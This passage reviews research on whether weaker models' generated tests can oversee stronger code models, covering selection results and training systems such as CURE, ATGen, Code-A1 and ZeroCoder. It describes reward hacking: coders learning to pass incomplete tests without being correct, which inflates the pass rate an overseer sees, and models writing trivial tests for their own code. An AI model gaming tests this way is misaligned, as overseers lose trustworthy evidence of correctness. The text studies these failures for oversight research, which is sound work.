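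The tests helped all three coders on all three collections. This is direct evidence that a small model's tests can improve a stronger coder's results, though Ma and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the trained test writer could solve itself. Llama 3 8B, a coder of the same size and family as the test writer, solved 53.6% of HumanEval+. But the coders are old, and the newest, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024.

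Accuracy grew steadily as the number of tests rose from one to 100. With GPT-4o as the test writer, the extra tests raised accuracy by about 11 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 points for Llama 3 70B. They helped most on the hardest problems that the coder could solve at all. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote much worse individual tests than the 70-billion-parameter Llama but caught up with it at 100 tests, possibly because its tests were more varied.

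Generating more programs did not always help. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the programs and the tests, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew. The researchers suspect that some of the additional programs were wrong but happened to pass the tests, as in the example with 1,000 problems.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), which trained a model to write inputs on which two programs disagree, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. Qwen3-235B wrote the code, and Qwen3-30B, which solves clearly fewer of the same problems itself, wrote the tests. The table shows the share of problems solved. Where two figures appear, the first is for choosing among 8 attempts and the second for choosing among 64.

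| Collection | Qwen3-30B alone | Qwen3-235B, random pick | Picked by 30B's complete tests | Picked with trained 30B's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Computing Olympiad | 62.8% | 75.4% | 78.7%, 77.5% | 83.0%, 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 74.7% | 79.3%, 80.3% | 81.6%, 82.9% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 37.1% | 40.4%, 39.5% | 45.9%, 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 23.6% | 26.7%, 27.1% | 29.9%, 31.2% |
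| CodeForces | 33.2% | 39.7% | 45.9%, 45.1% | 49.9%, 50.9% |

Selecting among the stronger coder's attempts with the weaker model's complete tests, which include expected outputs, improved its results by 2 to 6 points on all five collections. But on three of them, selecting from 64 attempts gave worse results than selecting from 8, even though 64 attempts are more likely to include a correct program. Selecting with the trained model's inputs gave better results on every collection, and those results kept improving with more attempts.

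Those inputs came without expected outputs, so the answer that most of the coder's attempts agreed on was treated as correct, even if most of them shared a mistake. The trained model had also learned from successful examples by Qwen3-235B, the coder it was checking, so some of its skill came from the stronger model.

Training mattered more than size. Without it, using Qwen3-30B or Qwen3-235B to choose test inputs for Qwen3-235B's programs led to 43.3% and 43.2% of OJBench problems being solved after selection, respectively. With the trained 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was 47.3%. ARBITER, a trained verifier of similar size, also improved selection among Qwen3-235B's programs, but it judged each program separately.

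### Passing tests as a reward

Using tests to select among a coder's programs doesn't change the coder, but training on the test results changes what it writes. In the earlier example, 30 of the coder's 100 programs are right, 63 are wrong and caught by the tests, and 7 are wrong but missed. If the coder is rewarded for passing the tests, the 7 missed programs get the same reward as the 30 right ones, so training pushes the coder towards both.

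Suppose, using invented numbers, that after training the coder writes 60 correct programs in 100, 35 wrong ones that pass the tests and 5 wrong ones that fail. It now writes twice as many correct programs as before, but only 63% of the programs that pass are correct, down from 81%. The tests catch 12.5% of its wrong programs, down from 90%. An overseer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 37% to 95%. In general, a model trained on incomplete tests can learn to pass them without being correct.

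Training on bad tests can also make a coder worse. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models as coders and rewarded a program only if it passed every test that the model itself had written before training. Average accuracy fell for all three. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B dropped from 34.7% to 31.1%, and it solved only 3 of the 60 hardest problems in one collection, down from 11. When the test writer, still untrained, wrote new tests at every step, this model's accuracy fell less, to 32.9%.

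The researchers attribute this to the tests becoming too weak to separate correct programs from plausible wrong ones as the coder improved. Wrong expected outputs probably contributed too. Before training, between 69% and 84% of this model's tests were correct, depending on the collection. Even at 84%, a correct program would pass five independent tests only 42% of the time, so the reward often penalized correct programs.

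### Training the test writer as well

One remedy is to improve the test writer during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with a system called CURE, in which a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The system runs every program on every test. A program's reward increases with each trusted test it passes, and these trusted tests come with the problem. A generated test that all the right programs pass gains a point for every wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any right program loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. This rule follows from the formula for the right program's lead.

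A simpler reward, which gives one point for any test that the correct programs pass, encourages easy tests. With that reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's reward.

Wang and colleagues say that CURE needs no ground-truth code, but it still needs trusted tests to decide which programs are right. Liang and colleagues point this out in their survey of model-written tests, and list other systems that use reference solutions during training.

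*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test writer on wrong programs that become increasingly hard to catch. The test writer sees a problem and a wrong program, and is rewarded for giving the correct expected output, which is checked with a reference solution, and for making the program fail. Once it can break a program, the system samples new ones from GPT-4o-mini and keeps one that passes the test writer's latest test but fails the human-written tests.

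The best version started from Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker coder than GPT-4o-mini in CURE's experiments. It was tested on 911 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong programs. It wrote a correct test that exposed the bug for 14.4% of them before training and 37.0% after. GPT-4o-mini did this for 17.2% of the same programs. So a weaker model can, with training, catch more of a stronger coder's bugs than the stronger coder can. On the hardest third of the programs, the trained model's rate was 21.1%, only slightly above GPT-4-turbo's 20.1%.

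The evasive programs contributed little of this, since the same training with a fixed set of wrong programs reached 34.0%. GPT-4o-mini itself was never trained. The system only searched its output for mistakes that the test writer had missed.

Changing the reward didn't overcome the difficulty of predicting outputs for awkward inputs. When Li and colleagues rewarded inputs for breaking programs whether or not the expected output was right, 62.6% of the inputs broke a program, up from 47.5% under a reward for complete successful tests. But the share of expected outputs that were right fell from 67.7% to 44.7%, and about 30% of tests succeeded under both rewards.

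*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models, one to write code and one to write tests. If one model does both and can read the program while it writes the tests, it can collect easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code. *Code-A1* avoids this by rewarding the coder more when its programs pass and the test writer more when they fail. The test writer's reward also depends on how many of its tests are valid, which stops it from succeeding with impossible ones. *Code-A1* also uses the reference solution to correct wrong expected outputs before the tests affect the coder.

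The system keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed, so that the coder doesn't repeat earlier mistakes. On short Python tasks, coders trained this way did slightly better than coders trained on human-written tests (66.2% against 65.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model).

One problem asks for all distinct triples in a list that add up to zero. An early program passed both the human-written tests and those from the untrained test writer, but it returned duplicate triples when numbers repeated. As training went on, the test writer began to use lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which expose the bug. Joint training is meant to produce this kind of gradual improvement, though a reference solution supplied the correct answers throughout.

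*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design in two stages. The model first learns to write tests that agree with the reference solution, and then to write tests that the current coder fails. In *ACE* (2026), the test writer supplies only inputs, and trusted tests are still used alongside them.

### Does the test writer keep pace?

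Code-A1 includes a small experiment on this, with the 3-billion-parameter coder and test writer from before and after training. The researchers used the test writer's tests to pick among the coder's programs. The table shows average accuracy on three collections of short tasks.

| Coder | No tests | Untrained test writer | Trained test writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
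| Trained | 66.2% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The untrained test writer corrected about 11% of the untrained coder's wrong picks, but only 4% of the trained coder's. Training the test writer raised these shares to about 13% and 5%, which was nowhere near enough to make up for the change in the coder. The drop may also be partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a coder's attempts more alike, which leaves the tests fewer correct programs to choose from.

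Fan and colleagues went furthest in removing trusted answers. Their full system, ZeroCoder, trains one model to write both code and tests, and uses a rule like CodeT's to decide which programs are probably right. It rewards the model for writing those programs. It also rewards a test if one of the chosen programs passes it, with a bonus for each mutant of that program that the test catches. With the bonus, the final version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 42.2% of the coding problems. Without it, the model solved 35.3%, barely more than before training.

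Without labels, accuracy for this model rose from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the rule. But the rules became less reliable during training. The researchers periodically checked the chosen programs against official tests, and for the fixed rules the share of wrong programs fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this selector drift. One rule, for example, assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which presumably becomes less true when training rewards programs and tests for agreeing with each other.

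The fix required only ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. Before each training step, the researchers chose the settings of the rule that picked correct programs most often on those ten. This version reached 42.2%, close to the result of training with trusted answers throughout. Ten problems worked about as well as 50 or 100. This is encouraging for an overseer, provided that someone can supply trusted answers to problems as hard as the ones the coder is working on. ZeroCoder used ordinary contest and interview problems.

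None of these training experiments used tests from a clearly weaker model to train a stronger coder. ZeroCoder used one model to write both code and tests, and Code-A1 started its coder and test writer from the same model. Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter test writer to train a 3-billion-parameter coder. In CURE, tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained a 14-billion-parameter coder about as well as trusted tests did, but the smaller model wasn't clearly weaker. It reasons at length before it answers and solved 74.6% of the problems in one collection, compared with 36.4% for the larger coder before training. The selection results are therefore much better evidence for weak overseers than the training results are. Training would put more strain on the tests, because the coder would have thousands of steps to learn what a weaker model doesn't check.
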